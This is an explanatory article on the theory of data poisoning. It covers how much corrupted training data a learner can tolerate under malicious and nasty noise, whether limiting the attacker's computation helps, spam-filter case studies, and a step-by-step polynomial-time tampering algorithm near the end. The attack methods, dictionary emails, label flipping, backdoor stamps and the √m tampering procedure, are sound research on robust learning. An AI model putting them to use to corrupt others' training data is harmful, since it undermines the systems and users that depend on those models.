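# How much poisoned training data a learner can tolerate when the attacker's computation is limited

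## The learner, the attacker and the two limits

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of a machine-learning system's training data, or adds to it, so that the trained model fails in a way the attacker wants. Anyone who trains a model on data from strangers runs this risk. Spam filters learn from mail that spammers send, and language models learn from web pages that anybody can write.

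Theorists have studied this problem since 1985, when Leslie Valiant asked what a learning algorithm can still achieve if an adversary controls a fixed share of its examples. The results since then are mostly discouraging, because even a small share can keep a learner from high accuracy. But the adversary in those proofs can carry out any computation, however long it takes, and no real attacker can do that. Most of cryptography depends on this difference between what is possible and what is feasible. A learner may tolerate more poisoned data if the attacker is limited to feasible computation. How much more depends on what counts as failure and whose computing power is limited.

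### From an email to a trained filter

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. They assumed that an organisation runs the filter on its users' incoming mail and retrains it every week or so on all the mail received so far. The organisation adds each message to the training set with a label, either spam or "ham" (legitimate mail). SpamBayes splits the messages into words and uses the whole training set to calculate how strongly each word indicates spam. To classify a new message, it combines the scores of the words that give the strongest evidence into a verdict of spam, ham or unsure.

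The attacker can influence the training data from the very start, by sending mail. Nelson and colleagues let the attacker write any body text but not the headers, and they assumed that every attack message enters the training set correctly labeled as spam. Even under these limits, a spam message containing an entire English dictionary (98,568 words) trains the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of about 10,000, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on.

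The contamination rate, written η, is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. Here it was about 1%. This figure understates the amount of poison because each attack message is very long. When dictionary emails made up 2% of the messages, they held seven times as many words as the original mail.

An attacker can also poison training data through its labels. Many mail services let users report messages as spam or not spam, and then train on the reports. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported masses of their own spam as legitimate. He recommended limiting how many examples any one user can contribute, which directly caps η. *SpamDam* (2024) presents an SMS spam detector that draws on reports people post on social networks, so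 an attacker with an account there can supply both the message and its label without knowing who is collecting them.

### What it means to learn

The standard mathematical account of learning comes from an earlier paper of Valiant's, from 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets it out roughly as follows. There is a set of possible inputs (emails, say, each described by a list of yes-or-no attributes) and an unknown probability distribution D over them. An unknown target function c gives every input its correct label. The learner knows only that c belongs to some class C of functions. It receives a training sample of pairs (x, c(x)), with each x an independent draw from D, and outputs a hypothesis h, its own rule for labelling inputs. The error of h is the chance that it mislabels a fresh input:

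error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], for x drawn from D.

An algorithm PAC-learns the class C (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if, for every target in C and every distribution D, it outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition must allow a nonzero error ε because some inputs are so rare that they may never appear in the sample, and a nonzero failure probability δ because the whole sample is occasionally unrepresentative by chance. Poisoning corrupts the sample, but the error still refers to fresh, clean examples.

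The obvious way to learn is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. The number of examples ERM needs depends on the richness of the hypothesis class, usually measured by its VC dimension.

ERM copes surprisingly well with bad data that nobody has aimed. Suppose each label flips at random with probability η. A hypothesis h disagrees with a training label either because h is wrong and the label is honest, or because h is right and the label has flipped. Adding the two cases, as Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, does, gives

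chance of disagreement = (1 − η)·error(h) + η·(1 − error(h)) = η + (1 − 2η)·error(h).

As long as η is below one half, this rises with error(h), so the best hypothesis on clean data is also the best on noisy data. A learner with enough examples can find it even when 49% of the labels are wrong, though the sample size in Diochnos's bound includes a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 2,500 at that noise rate. A learner can therefore still succeed with a large amount of bad data, but this becomes harder when somebody chooses the bad data.

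### Three things an attacker may want

The attacker in the dictionary attack wants to raise the filter's overall error. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) calls this an untargeted attack. The paper distinguishes it from targeted attacks, which force particular outputs on selected inputs, and from backdoors, which cause mistakes only when the input contains a trigger. The amount of poison a learner can tolerate is different for each type of attack.

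As an example of a targeted attack, Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants a rival's bid to be filtered as spam. The contractor sends the bid's recipient spam containing the rival's name, products and staff. With 100 such messages against an inbox of 5,000, and an even chance of guessing each word of the bid correctly, the filter misclassified the bid 32% of the time. As a defence, Nelson and colleagues tried measuring each message's effect on accuracy before letting the filter train on it. In a small test, this caught every dictionary email without flagging any ordinary spam, but it could not distinguish the bid-blocking emails from ordinary spam, because the message they cause the filter to misclassify has not arrived yet.

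In PAC terms, a single email has almost no weight under D, so a hypothesis can meet its target error and still get that email wrong every time. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, studied an attacker who can replace each training example with some fixed probability, but only with correctly labelled examples. They proved that if the class contains a hypothesis that fits the clean data perfectly, such an attacker cannot prevent PAC learning at any constant replacement probability below 100%. They also proved that the attacker can still make a mistake on one chosen input more likely, provided the learner already had some chance of getting that input wrong.

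*SpamDam* tests a backdoor attack in which the attacker adds a distinctive stamp to harmless messages and reports them as spam. Clean test messages do not carry the stamp, so the filter could have an error rate of zero on them even with the backdoor in place.

### What the attacker sees and what it may change

An attacker model fixes the limit on data: how many examples the attacker controls, who picks them, and what may go in their place.

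| Attacker model | What the attacker sees | What it may change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious noise | The learning algorithm and the examples so far, but not later ones | Each example comes under its control independently with probability η; it may replace input and label with anything |
| Nasty noise | The whole clean sample, before it acts | Examples of its own choosing, about a share η of the sample; it may replace input and label with anything |
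| Correct labels only | The same as under malicious noise | Each example comes under its control independently with probability η; the replacement must carry its true label |
| Insertion only | Varies; a spammer may know only what language the victim reads | Nothing already in the data; it adds a limited number of new examples |

Insertion resembles malicious noise. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, point out that an attacker under malicious noise can in effect only add bad examples to a clean sample, whereas under nasty noise it can also remove good examples of its choice. Requiring correct labels restricts the attacker, but it also makes the poisoned examples hard to identify, because each one could have come from the honest source. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that PAC learning is no longer always possible if this attacker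 can choose which examples to replace after seeing them.

Being able to pick matters a great deal, and Diochnos has an example that isolates it. Let the attacker flip labels and do nothing else. If coin tosses decide which labels it may flip, ERM over a finite class that contains the target still succeeds at any rate below one half, given enough data. Now let the attacker choose. The inputs are long strings of bits, all equally likely, and the functions to learn depend only on how many 1s a string contains. For each possible count of 1s, ERM amounts to a majority vote among the training examples with that count. The attacker selects a few counts that together cover just over a share ε of all strings, and flips slightly more than half of the labels within each. This costs it only a little over ε/2 of the sample, and the learner now gets every string with those counts wrong, which puts its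 error above the target. Coin tosses would have spread the flips evenly, leaving an honest majority everywhere. (When the attacker may rewrite inputs as well as labels, coin tosses do not save the learner either: the tolerable rate of malicious noise lies below ε itself.)

### Limits on computation

None of these models specifies a limit on the attacker's computation. Theorists usually set that limit at polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size n, such as n² or n³. An algorithm or attacker that stays within this limit is called efficient. For n = 100, n² is ten thousand steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second some forty trillion years. An unlimited attacker can run for any length of time, but it can still corrupt only as much of the data as the contamination rate allows.

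Encryption is the standard example of a task that is secure only against attackers with limited computation. Two people share a secret 128-bit key and use it to scramble long messages. An attacker with unlimited computation who intercepts a message can try all 2¹²⁸ keys, and in practice only the right one will produce readable text. At a billion billion keys a second, that search takes around ten trillion years, and the users rely on the eavesdropper not having that much time. Security against an unlimited attacker would require a key as long as everything it protects.

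As far as anyone knows, one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, make this possible. A function f is one-way if an efficient algorithm can compute f(x) from x but, when x is random, every efficient algorithm given f(x) has only a negligible chance of finding any input that produces the same output. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would settle whether P equals NP. Blanc and colleagues describe their existence as arguably the weakest assumption in cryptography, and many results about learning assume it.

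One-way functions make digital signatures possible. The signer uses a secret key to sign messages and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signatures. A scheme is secure if an efficient attacker, even after obtaining signatures on many messages of its own choice, has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new one. An attacker with unlimited computation can break any such scheme by trying every possible signature until one passes the check. If training examples were signed, a learner could throw out those that an efficient attacker had altered.

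The learner also has limited computing power. This limit is easy to confuse with the attacker's, partly because proofs about either one use the same cryptography. But limiting the attacker's computation can only increase the amount of poisoned data the learner can tolerate, while limiting the learner's can only decrease it.

Blanc and colleagues show how far it can fall. A learner with unlimited time can run ERM by brute force, trying every function in the class, and it reaches an error proportional to η under malicious and nasty noise alike. For efficient learners the two can be very different. If one-way functions exist, then for any ratio r, however large, there is a class of functions that an efficient learner can learn to high accuracy with malicious noise at some rate η, while with nasty noise at rate η/r no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy. (This holds when the inputs follow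 one fixed distribution. If the learner has to succeed under every distribution, the gap all but disappears.)

The construction hides a secret key inside each function. On some inputs, the function's values give an encoding of the key, with each bit repeated many times. On the rest, they are the output of a pseudorandom function, which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses without the key. Because the encoding is mostly 0s, an attacker under nasty noise can relabel the few 1s as 0s, and the learner then cannot tell one key from another. Under malicious noise, the attacker cannot remove the honest examples and can only add contradictory ones. When the learner sees both labels for the same bit, it treats that bit as unknown. It then works out a short list of possible keys from the other bits and tests them on the remaining examples. The cryptography limits only the learner,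 and the attack takes almost no computation, so this theorem gives no reason to think that an attacker with less computing power would be less dangerous.

An attack that is efficient in theory can also be infeasible in practice, and an inefficient one can be feasible. Polynomial time describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, but the number at any given size can still be large or small. An attack that takes n¹⁰ steps is efficient, yet at n = 1,000 it would run for about thirty thousand years at a billion billion steps a second. One machine can search all 40-bit keys in under half an hour, since that takes only about a trillion steps, even though searching all keys of a given length is not efficient.

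The attack of Mahloujifar and colleagues on a chosen input, for example, runs in polynomial time. But each time the attacker has a chance to tamper, it has to estimate how training would turn out on average over the examples still to come, which means simulating the training many times. This takes little computation for a small spam filter, but hardly anyone could afford it for a large language model, where a single training run can cost many millions of dollars.

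The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is at the other extreme. Nelson and colleagues worked out that the words in an attack message do not interfere with one another, so the best message contains every word the victim might receive. The attacker needs only a word list and about a hundred emails, so no limit on its computation, theoretical or financial, would prevent the attack.

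## Proofs about an attacker with unlimited computation

Under malicious noise, the attacker gains control of each training example with probability η and may replace it with anything. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993 that once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), no learner can guarantee an error below ε, however much data it has and however long it runs. Their theorem allows the attacker unlimited computation, but the attack in Diochnos's short version of the proof needs hardly any, so an attacker with limited computation could still carry it out.

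### One mislabelled input

Practically every class worth learning contains two functions, c₁ and c₂, that agree on some input u and disagree on some input v. For example, suppose c₁ marks a message as spam if it contains the words "free" and "prize", while c₂ also requires the word "click". A message with all three words is spam under both rules, so it can serve as u. A message with "free" and "prize" but not "click" is spam only under c₁, so it can serve as v.

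Let the input distribution put probability 1 − ε on u and ε on v, where ε < 1/2, and let one of the two functions be the target. The learner's error must be strictly below ε. Mislabeling v gives an error of at least ε, and mislabeling u gives an even larger error, so the learner must label both points correctly.

The attacker has one move. Whenever it gains control of an example, it submits v with the wrong label. The learner then receives:

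- u with its correct label, with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε)
- v with its correct label, with probability (1 − η)ε
- v with the wrong label, with probability η

The two labels of v turn up equally often when η = (1 − η)ε, and solving this for η gives

η = ε/(1 + ε).

At this rate the learner cannot tell whether the target is c₁ or c₂. If the target is c₁, the honest copies of v are labeled "spam" and the poisoned copies "ham", and if it is c₂, the labels are swapped. The training data have the same distribution in both cases, so more data does not help. A learner that labels v correctly with probability 1 − δ when the target is c₁ will label it wrongly with the same probability when the target is c₂.

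For a target error of 5%, the critical rate is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.76%. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 examples would contain around 9,048 copies of u, 476 honest copies of v and 476 poisoned ones. An attacker with a higher rate can use the excess to submit honest examples, so the learner fails at the critical rate and every rate above it. For a target error of 1%, the critical rate falls to about 0.99%.

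The attack works only if the attacker can rewrite inputs. If it could only change labels, it would control about 24 of the 500 or so copies of v, too few to overturn the honest majority. By rewriting inputs, it can turn all of its poisoned examples into copies of v, the one input where the learner is vulnerable.

### What the attacker has to know

This attacker stores one example and submits it at every opportunity. It does not simulate the training. The malicious noise model lets it know the learning algorithm, but it does not need to, because the same attack defeats every algorithm. The attack runs in polynomial time, so the bound stays at ε/(1 + ε) when the attacker is limited to polynomial time.

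To carry out this attack, the attacker must know v and its correct label. If its rate is above the critical rate, it must also know how often v occurs among the honest examples, so that the wrong copies of v don't outnumber the honest ones. If they did, a learner that knew this could choose the minority label. Under malicious noise, the attacker sees the earlier examples, so it can read the label off the first honest copy of v and estimate the frequency by counting.

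For ordinary classes, finding u and v is easy, because anyone who knows what form the spam rules take can write down the two messages. Someone could perhaps design a class in which such pairs are hard to find, but the search would only have to succeed once, and the attacker could then store the pair as a fixed string. Cryptographers commonly allow an efficient attacker this kind of prepared advice.

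Kearns and Li's theorem concerns learners that must succeed under every distribution, so its proof can use one with all its weight on two inputs. A real attacker cannot choose the distribution, and a single email will rarely make up 5% of an organisation's mail. A version of the argument still works if the attacker knows a second function in the class that differs from the target on about a share ε of the inputs. The attacker submits inputs from the region where the two differ, with the second function's labels. If it can draw inputs from the distribution and evaluate both functions, it needs about 1/ε draws per poisoned example (20 draws when ε is 5%), which takes little computation. But finding a suitable second function could be very hard for some classes and distributions. A limit on the attacker's computation might help the learner in those cases, which the theorem does not settle.

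In the distribution-free setting, limiting the attacker's computation cannot raise the tolerance if nothing else changes. This condition matters because the PAC model allows any input with any label as a training example, so the attacker doesn't have to forge anything, whereas it would have to forge signatures if the examples were signed.

### Nasty noise doubles the damage

In the nasty noise model, the attacker sees the whole clean sample and chooses which examples to replace. Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced this model in 2002. They proved that ERM reaches an error of about 2η, and that no learner can do better if it must output a deterministic hypothesis, meaning one that always gives the same input the same label.

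In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) use a counting argument to explain why ERM can do so badly. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and η is 5%, so the attacker replaces 500 of them. The target function disagrees with at most those 500. ERM picks the function with the fewest disagreements, so its choice also disagrees with at most 500 examples. However, that choice may fit every poisoned example and get 500 of the remaining honest ones wrong. It may also be wrong on all 500 honest examples that the attacker removed, since the learner never saw them. Together, these are 1,000 mistakes on the original clean sample, or 10%.

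The attack that forces this error on every deterministic learner again uses two functions that differ on a single input x*, which here has probability 2η. With η at 5%, the clean sample contains about 1,000 copies of x*, and the attacker relabels half of them. The learner then receives about 500 copies with each label, whichever function is the target. It must choose one label for x*, so for one of the two targets it will be wrong on 10% of all inputs. It can guarantee an error below 5% only if the contamination rate is below 2.5%.

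Under malicious noise, the attacker had to match every honest copy of v with a poisoned copy. Here, each relabelled example removes an honest copy and adds a poisoned one, so the same number of changes can neutralise an input with about twice the weight. The attacker needs no more computation than before, since it only goes through the sample and flips every second label on x*.

### Answering with a coin toss

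In both attacks the learner faces an even split of labels and must choose one. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, considers this requirement unreasonable, because the attacker's labels look like coin tosses and a sensible forecaster would give each label a probability of one half. He therefore studies randomised hypotheses, which assign a probability to each label. Their error is the probability of a mistake over both the random input and the hypothesis's own randomness.

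If the learner answers with a fair coin on v, its error is half the weight of v, whichever function is the target. It cannot improve on this in both cases. The data look the same either way, and any lean towards one label reduces the error in one case by exactly as much as it increases it in the other. Under malicious noise, the largest weight w that the attacker can neutralise satisfies η = (1 − η)w, so w is η/(1 − η). The lowest error that any learner can guarantee is therefore at least

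½ · η/(1 − η).

At η = 5%, a deterministic hypothesis can be forced to an error of 5.26%, and a randomised one to 2.63%.

For a long time nobody knew whether a practical number of examples was enough to reach this lower figure, half of η/(1 − η). In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed how to approach it with more examples than there are possible inputs, but with a practical number they only got to 6/7 of η/(1 − η). Blanc's learner reaches half with a practical number of examples.

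His method rests on a condition that the learner can check without knowing which examples are poisoned. Take any function c in the class, and divide the training sample into the examples whose labels c fits and those it does not. The hypothesis's expected number of mistakes on the examples that c fits must be no more than half the number of examples that c does not fit. The learner imposes this condition for every c at once. One of these functions is the true target, which fits all the honest examples, so the examples it does not fit are all poisoned and make up at most a share η of the sample. The hypothesis therefore makes at most ηn/2 expected mistakes on the (1 − η)n honest examples, which is exactly the rate above. (These counts leave out sampling error, which more data can make as small as the learner likes.)

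Blanc proves that some hypothesis always satisfies all the conditions at once, and shows how to find it. The learner starts with any function in the class. It then searches for the function whose condition is most badly violated, adds some of that function to its mixture, and repeats. Each search is an ERM problem with weighted examples. To come within α of the best possible error, the learner needs on the order of 1/α rounds and d/α² examples, where d is the VC dimension. The final hypothesis usually labels an input by a majority vote of seven functions drawn at random from the mixture.

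### What the learner gains from knowing the inputs

The same learner also works under nasty noise. It makes at most ηn/2 expected mistakes on the honest examples it can see and at most ηn on the removed ones, so its total error is at most 1.5η. Before Blanc's paper, the best known lower bound for randomised hypotheses was η, which the attack on x* gives when the learner tosses a coin. Blanc found a better attack and proved that 1.5η is optimal.

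The attack combines a disputed input with a hidden one. It uses a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, so that the label of one input gives no information about the label of another. Suppose there are 903 of these inputs and 10,000 examples, with η at 5%. In the clean sample, 901 ordinary inputs appear 10 times each. One special input, call it a, appears 490 times, and another, b, appears 500 times. (These are the expected counts.)

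The attacker changes all 500 copies of b, turning 490 into copies of a with the wrong label and flipping the labels of the other 10. The learner now sees 980 copies of a, split evenly between the two labels, and 902 other inputs that each appear 10 times with a consistent label. One of those 902 is b, and its label is wrong, but the learner can't tell it from the rest. The learner's best policy is to guess the label of a at random and trust the labels everywhere else. Its error on the clean distribution is then half of 4.9% from a plus the full 5% from b, or 7.45%. With more inputs of this kind, the error approaches 7.5%.

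This attacker also does no difficult computation. It needs to know the distribution and the correct labels of two inputs, and then it only makes substitutions.

The attack fails if the learner knows how often each input should appear, because it will notice that b appeared only 10 times instead of about 500. The learner still doesn't know b's correct label, but it can toss a coin for b too, which lowers the error to about 4.95%. Blanc proves more generally that a learner that knows the input distribution can get arbitrarily close to an error of η under nasty noise, and that no learner can guarantee a lower error.

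For each function c, the learner estimates what fraction of the examples the attacker would have had to change if c were the target. It counts labels that contradict c and inputs that appear more often than they should. The learner then looks for a hypothesis whose error relative to each c is no larger than the estimate for that c. For the true target the estimate is at most about η, so the error is too. The learner can use a clean, unlabelled sample instead of a full description of the distribution, though the sample has to be somewhat larger than the labelled one. For a spam filter, this would be a trustworthy collection of ordinary mail that nobody has sorted into spam and non-spam.

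The table gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee when 5% of the data are poisoned, and the contamination rate at which it can no longer guarantee an error of 5%. Blanc proves or cites each formula.

| Attacker | Hypothesis | Lowest error at η = 5% | Tolerance for ε = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious noise | Deterministic | η/(1 − η) = 5.26% | 4.76% |
| Malicious noise | Randomised | ½ · η/(1 − η) = 2.63% | 9.09% |
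| Nasty noise | Deterministic | 2η = 10% | 2.5% |
| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | Randomised | 1.5η = 7.5% | 3.33% |
| Nasty noise, input distribution known | Randomised | η = 5% | 5% |

Randomised hypotheses nearly double the tolerance to malicious noise. Blanc shows that the deterministic bounds are worse only because of heavy inputs, meaning single inputs that make up a noticeable share of the distribution. If there are none, the learner can toss a coin once for each input and keep the result. The mistakes then average out across inputs, so a deployed system can use a deterministic hypothesis and do about as well as with a randomised one.

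All of these gains come from what the learner knows and how it may answer. The learners in the table withstand attackers with unlimited computation, and the attacks that match their guarantees only relabel or swap a few examples. So when the learner has unlimited time, its worst-case guarantee is the same against an efficient attacker as against an unlimited one.

### What limits on the learner cost

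Blanc's learner for malicious noise is efficient only if it has an ERM oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that solves any ERM problem for the class in one step. His learner for nasty noise with a known distribution was not efficient even with such an oracle, because it searched through all combinations of functions. Klivans and colleagues removed that search, and their learner, which also gets within any chosen margin of η, runs in polynomial time given the oracle.

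The proof models the task as a game played over many rounds. In each round, the learner holds a weighted mixture of functions from the class and takes their majority vote as its hypothesis. It then shifts weight towards each function for which the hypothesis errs by more than that function's estimated corruption allows. Standard results on such games guarantee that, averaged over the rounds, the hypotheses do well against every fixed function in the class, including the unknown target.

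Klivans and colleagues point out that the oracle's task, ERM, is NP-hard in the worst case even for linear classifiers, which add up weighted attributes and compare the total with a threshold. They also give learners that need no oracle when the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian, and low-degree polynomials approximate the functions being learned well. For a single linear classifier with n attributes, they prove a running time of n raised to roughly the power 1/ε², where ε is now the margin above η. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the exponent is around 100 before constants and logarithms. The running time is polynomial in n for any fixed margin, but nobody could run an algorithm that actually took that long.

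A more general method, which Blanc and colleagues attribute to Kearns and Li, converts any efficient learner for clean data into one that tolerates some malicious noise. If the original learner needs m examples, the converted one tolerates a noise rate on the order of (log m)/m. It can do this by training on many separate batches of m examples. At η = (ln m)/m, each batch has a probability of about 1/m of containing no poison, so a few times m batches will usually include a clean one. The learner can then test the resulting hypotheses against each other. For m = 1,000, this rate is about 0.7%, well below the 4.76% that ERM could tolerate for a target error of 5%, and it falls as m grows.

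Blanc and colleagues show that nasty noise is hardly worse than malicious noise for a learner with limited time that must succeed under every distribution. They convert any such learner with error τ under malicious noise at rate η into an efficient learner with error about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate.

They argue that removing honest examples, which only the nasty attacker can do, has the same effect as drawing the inputs from a slightly different distribution, so a learner that succeeds under every distribution will still succeed. The extra η in the formula covers the removed inputs, all of which the learner may get wrong. At η = 5%, the formula turns the malicious-noise errors of 5.26% and 2.63% into 10% and 7.5%, which are the optimal values for nasty noise in the table.

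The nasty attacker also sees the whole sample before it acts. This matters little, because Blanc and Valiant had already shown that if a learner can withstand an attacker that commits to its changes in advance, it can also withstand one that sees the sample first, given a polynomially larger sample.

For a fixed distribution, though, the gap can be arbitrarily large if one-way functions exist. Blanc and colleagues prove this using a class with a hidden key, which the nasty attacker erases by relabelling the few 1s in the key's encoding as 0s. This attacker is efficient. The public definition of the class specifies which inputs encode the key, so the attacker compares each input with a fixed threshold and, if the input lies on the key side and its label is 1, changes the label to 0. This takes one step per example and doesn't require knowing the key or breaking any cryptography. The attacker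 stays within its allowance because at most a share η of the key's encoding consists of 1s, and only about half of all inputs lie on the key side. However, it must be free to choose which examples to change. A malicious attacker with the same computing power, whose opportunities come at random, would miss most of the 1s.

With unlimited time, the learner could try every key and still reach a low error. So in this class the learner succeeds if neither side's computation is limited, and fails if both sides have to run in polynomial time. Assuming realistic computing power for both sides can therefore favour the attacker.

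The proof makes the ratio between the two noise rates large by making both rates tiny. In the smaller of its two settings, the nasty rate is 2⁻¹⁶. An efficient learner can then tolerate about 133 poisoned examples per million under malicious noise, but about 15 per million are enough to defeat it under nasty noise, a ratio of almost nine. For a ratio of about 40, the nasty rate must fall to 2⁻⁸⁰, which is less than one example in 10²⁴. A different construction might give better constants, but this theorem does not show that nasty noise is 40 times as harmful to a spam filter.

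The gap between malicious and nasty noise also cannot be large for a broad group of learners. Blanc and colleagues consider algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that if the sample contains the same input with both labels, the pair has no effect on the outcome. Many common methods do this, including those that use only the average correlation between the labels and various features. Against such a learner, a malicious attacker can imitate a nasty one by using twice as many corrupted examples. To replace an honest example, it adds a copy with the opposite label, which cancels the honest one, and then adds the bad example it wanted. An efficient learner of this kind that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can therefore be turned into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2, with almost the same accuracy. The factor of two is unavoidable if one-way functions exist.

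The learner that tolerates malicious noise in the keyed class uses contradictions to tell which bits of the key are unreliable, so it does not belong to this group. Blanc and colleagues describe their class as artificial and leave open whether using contradictions helps in this way for any natural class.

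## Proofs that an efficient attacker can also succeed

The attacks on overall error in the previous section take almost no computation, because the attacker only submits or relabels a few inputs over and over. Papers from 2017 to 2019 proved that a polynomial-time attacker can also do almost as well as an unlimited one when it wants one particular email misjudged and may submit only correctly labelled examples, as long as the learner already had a reasonable chance of failing with no attacker present. This seemed a likely place for a limit on computation to help the learner, because the attacker must work out which correctly labelled examples will cause the mistake, and that could be a very hard calculation for a complicated learner.

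This chance, written μ, comes from the random choice of training data. A filter may judge a borderline email correctly when trained on one honest collection of mail and incorrectly when trained on another. If it gets the email wrong for one collection in ten, μ is 10%. The attacker wants to raise the failure probability from μ to a higher value ρ.

### Tampering with examples at random

For the attacker who can replace each example with probability p, always with a correct label, Mahloujifar and colleagues worked out in 2017 how much more likely failure becomes. If the learner is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same model from the same data, a polynomial-time attacker can raise the failure probability to at least

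ρ = μ / (1 − p(1 − μ)),

apart from an error that it can make as small as it likes by computing for longer.

The guaranteed increase is modest. If the learner fails 10% of the time without an attack, an attacker who controls 10% of the examples is guaranteed to raise the failure probability only to 11%. To guarantee 50%, the attacker would have to control 89% of the examples.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also considered an attacker that cannot make up examples. It can only keep each example it controls or replace it with a fresh draw from the honest source. In the same case, this attacker still reaches 10.9%, so it gets nearly all of the guaranteed gain just by discarding some of the honest data.

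More computation would not necessarily help, because what limits the attacker may be the random selection of the examples it controls. Suppose a filter judges an email from a certain supplier correctly if its training mail includes at least one earlier message from that supplier, and wrongly otherwise. If a million training emails include 2.3 such messages on average, the chance that there are none is e^(−2.3), or about 10%. The attacker's best strategy, whatever its computing power, is to replace every supplier message it gets control of. With p at 10%, it gets control of one in ten of them on average, which leaves an average of 2.07 and raises the failure probability to 12.6%. If it could choose which emails to replace, it could make failure certain by replacing all the supplier's messages, an average of only 2.3 emails.

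### Why about √m changes are enough

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, gave the attacker that choice. Their attacker sees the whole sample of m examples before it acts and has unlimited computation, though it must still use correct labels. They proved that it can make a deterministic learner fail every time by changing, on average, at most

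√(m · ln(1/μ) / 2)

examples. For a million examples and μ = 10%, this is 1,073 examples, or about 0.1% of the data.

The result relies on a phenomenon called concentration of measure. Suppose that each training email contains the word "invoice" with probability one half, and that a filter misclassifies a certain email if at least 500,641 of its million training emails contain the word. The number of emails with the word averages 500,000 and has a standard deviation of 500, so without an attack it reaches 500,641 in only about one sample out of ten. But a typical sample falls 641 emails short, so an attacker can make the filter misclassify the email by changing just 0.064% of the data.

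The invoice filter simply counts, but the theorem covers any outcome that depends on m independent examples, however complicated the dependence. The proof is short. For a given sample, let d be the smallest number of examples that the attacker would have to change to make training fail. Changing one example changes d by at most one. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, shows that a quantity like this rarely falls far below its average: the probability that it is lower by t or more is at most e^(−2t²/m). Now, d is zero for exactly those samples on which training fails anyway, and these have probability μ. If the average of d is a, it follows that

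μ ≤ e^(−2a²/m),

and solving for a gives the bound above.

This argument shows that a small set of changes exists, but not how to find one. There are more than 10^3,400 ways to pick a thousand examples out of a million, even before the attacker considers what to put in their place. Guessing does not work either. In the invoice example, swapping a thousand randomly chosen emails for fresh ones typically changes the count by only about 20, when the attacker needs 641. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, proved that the difficulty is not limited to this example. In some cases, any method that only tests samples within about √m changes of the original needs exponentially many tests. An efficient attacker therefore has to learn something from samples very different from the one it will submit.

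### A method from coin tossing

The method came from research on collective coin tossing. Suppose n people who don't trust one another want to agree on a random bit. They each send one message in turn, and a public rule turns the list of messages into 0 or 1. An attacker who wants to control the result can take over some of the senders. In 2018 Kalai, Komargodski and Raz proved that an attacker who takes over about √n senders can make one outcome almost certain in any protocol of this form.

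Training a model has the same structure. The examples are the messages, the learner is the public rule, and the bit is 1 if training fails. But the attack of Kalai and her colleagues was unsuitable for poisoning without changes. It took exponential time, and the attacker could not choose which way to push the bit, so using it to poison a spam filter might make the filter more reliable.

The attacker could not choose the direction because it had to pick which senders to take over before seeing their messages. In the supplier example, an attacker who must choose in advance which thousand emails to replace will almost certainly miss the two or three that matter, but one who sees each email first can replace them all. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, therefore let their attacker see each example before deciding whether to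 replace it. They adapted a simpler attack that Kalai and her colleagues had described for protocols with one-bit messages, and showed that their version runs in polynomial time.

The result also applies to coin tossing itself. A polynomial-time attacker who sees each message before it is sent can force the outcome it wants with 99% probability by replacing on the order of √n of the n messages.

### The algorithm, step by step

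The attacker must be able to run the learning algorithm, draw fresh correctly labelled examples from the honest source, and check whether the bad outcome has happened. The bad outcome can be anything the attacker can check efficiently, such as the trained filter misjudging one chosen email.

The attacker goes through the m examples in order and tracks the current chance of failure, which is the probability that training will fail if the examples so far stay as they are and the rest are honest. It estimates this probability by repeatedly filling in the rest of the sample with random honest examples, training the learner and checking the outcome. These simulated samples can be very different from the real one, so the attacker avoids the problem with testing only nearby samples.

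For each example, it does the following:

1. It draws several candidate replacements from the honest source and estimates the chance of failure after each one. If the best candidate raises the chance by at least a threshold τ, the attacker submits that candidate, whatever the original example was.
2. If no candidate raises the chance that much, the attacker looks at the original. If the original lowers the chance by at least τ, the attacker replaces it with the best candidate.
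3. Otherwise, it leaves the original in place.

The threshold is proportional to μ/√m. For a million examples, with μ at 10% and a target of 90%, it is about 0.003 percentage points.

In the supplier example, an ordinary email changes the chance of failure by much less than this, so the attacker leaves it alone. A message from the supplier would drop the chance to zero, so the attacker replaces it. In the invoice example, an email with the word raises the chance by about 0.018 percentage points, so the attacker submits one at every step from the start until the chance reaches almost 99%. This takes about 3,500 emails, half of which would have contained the word anyway. After that, the attacker mostly waits, and steps in again if the chance starts to fall.

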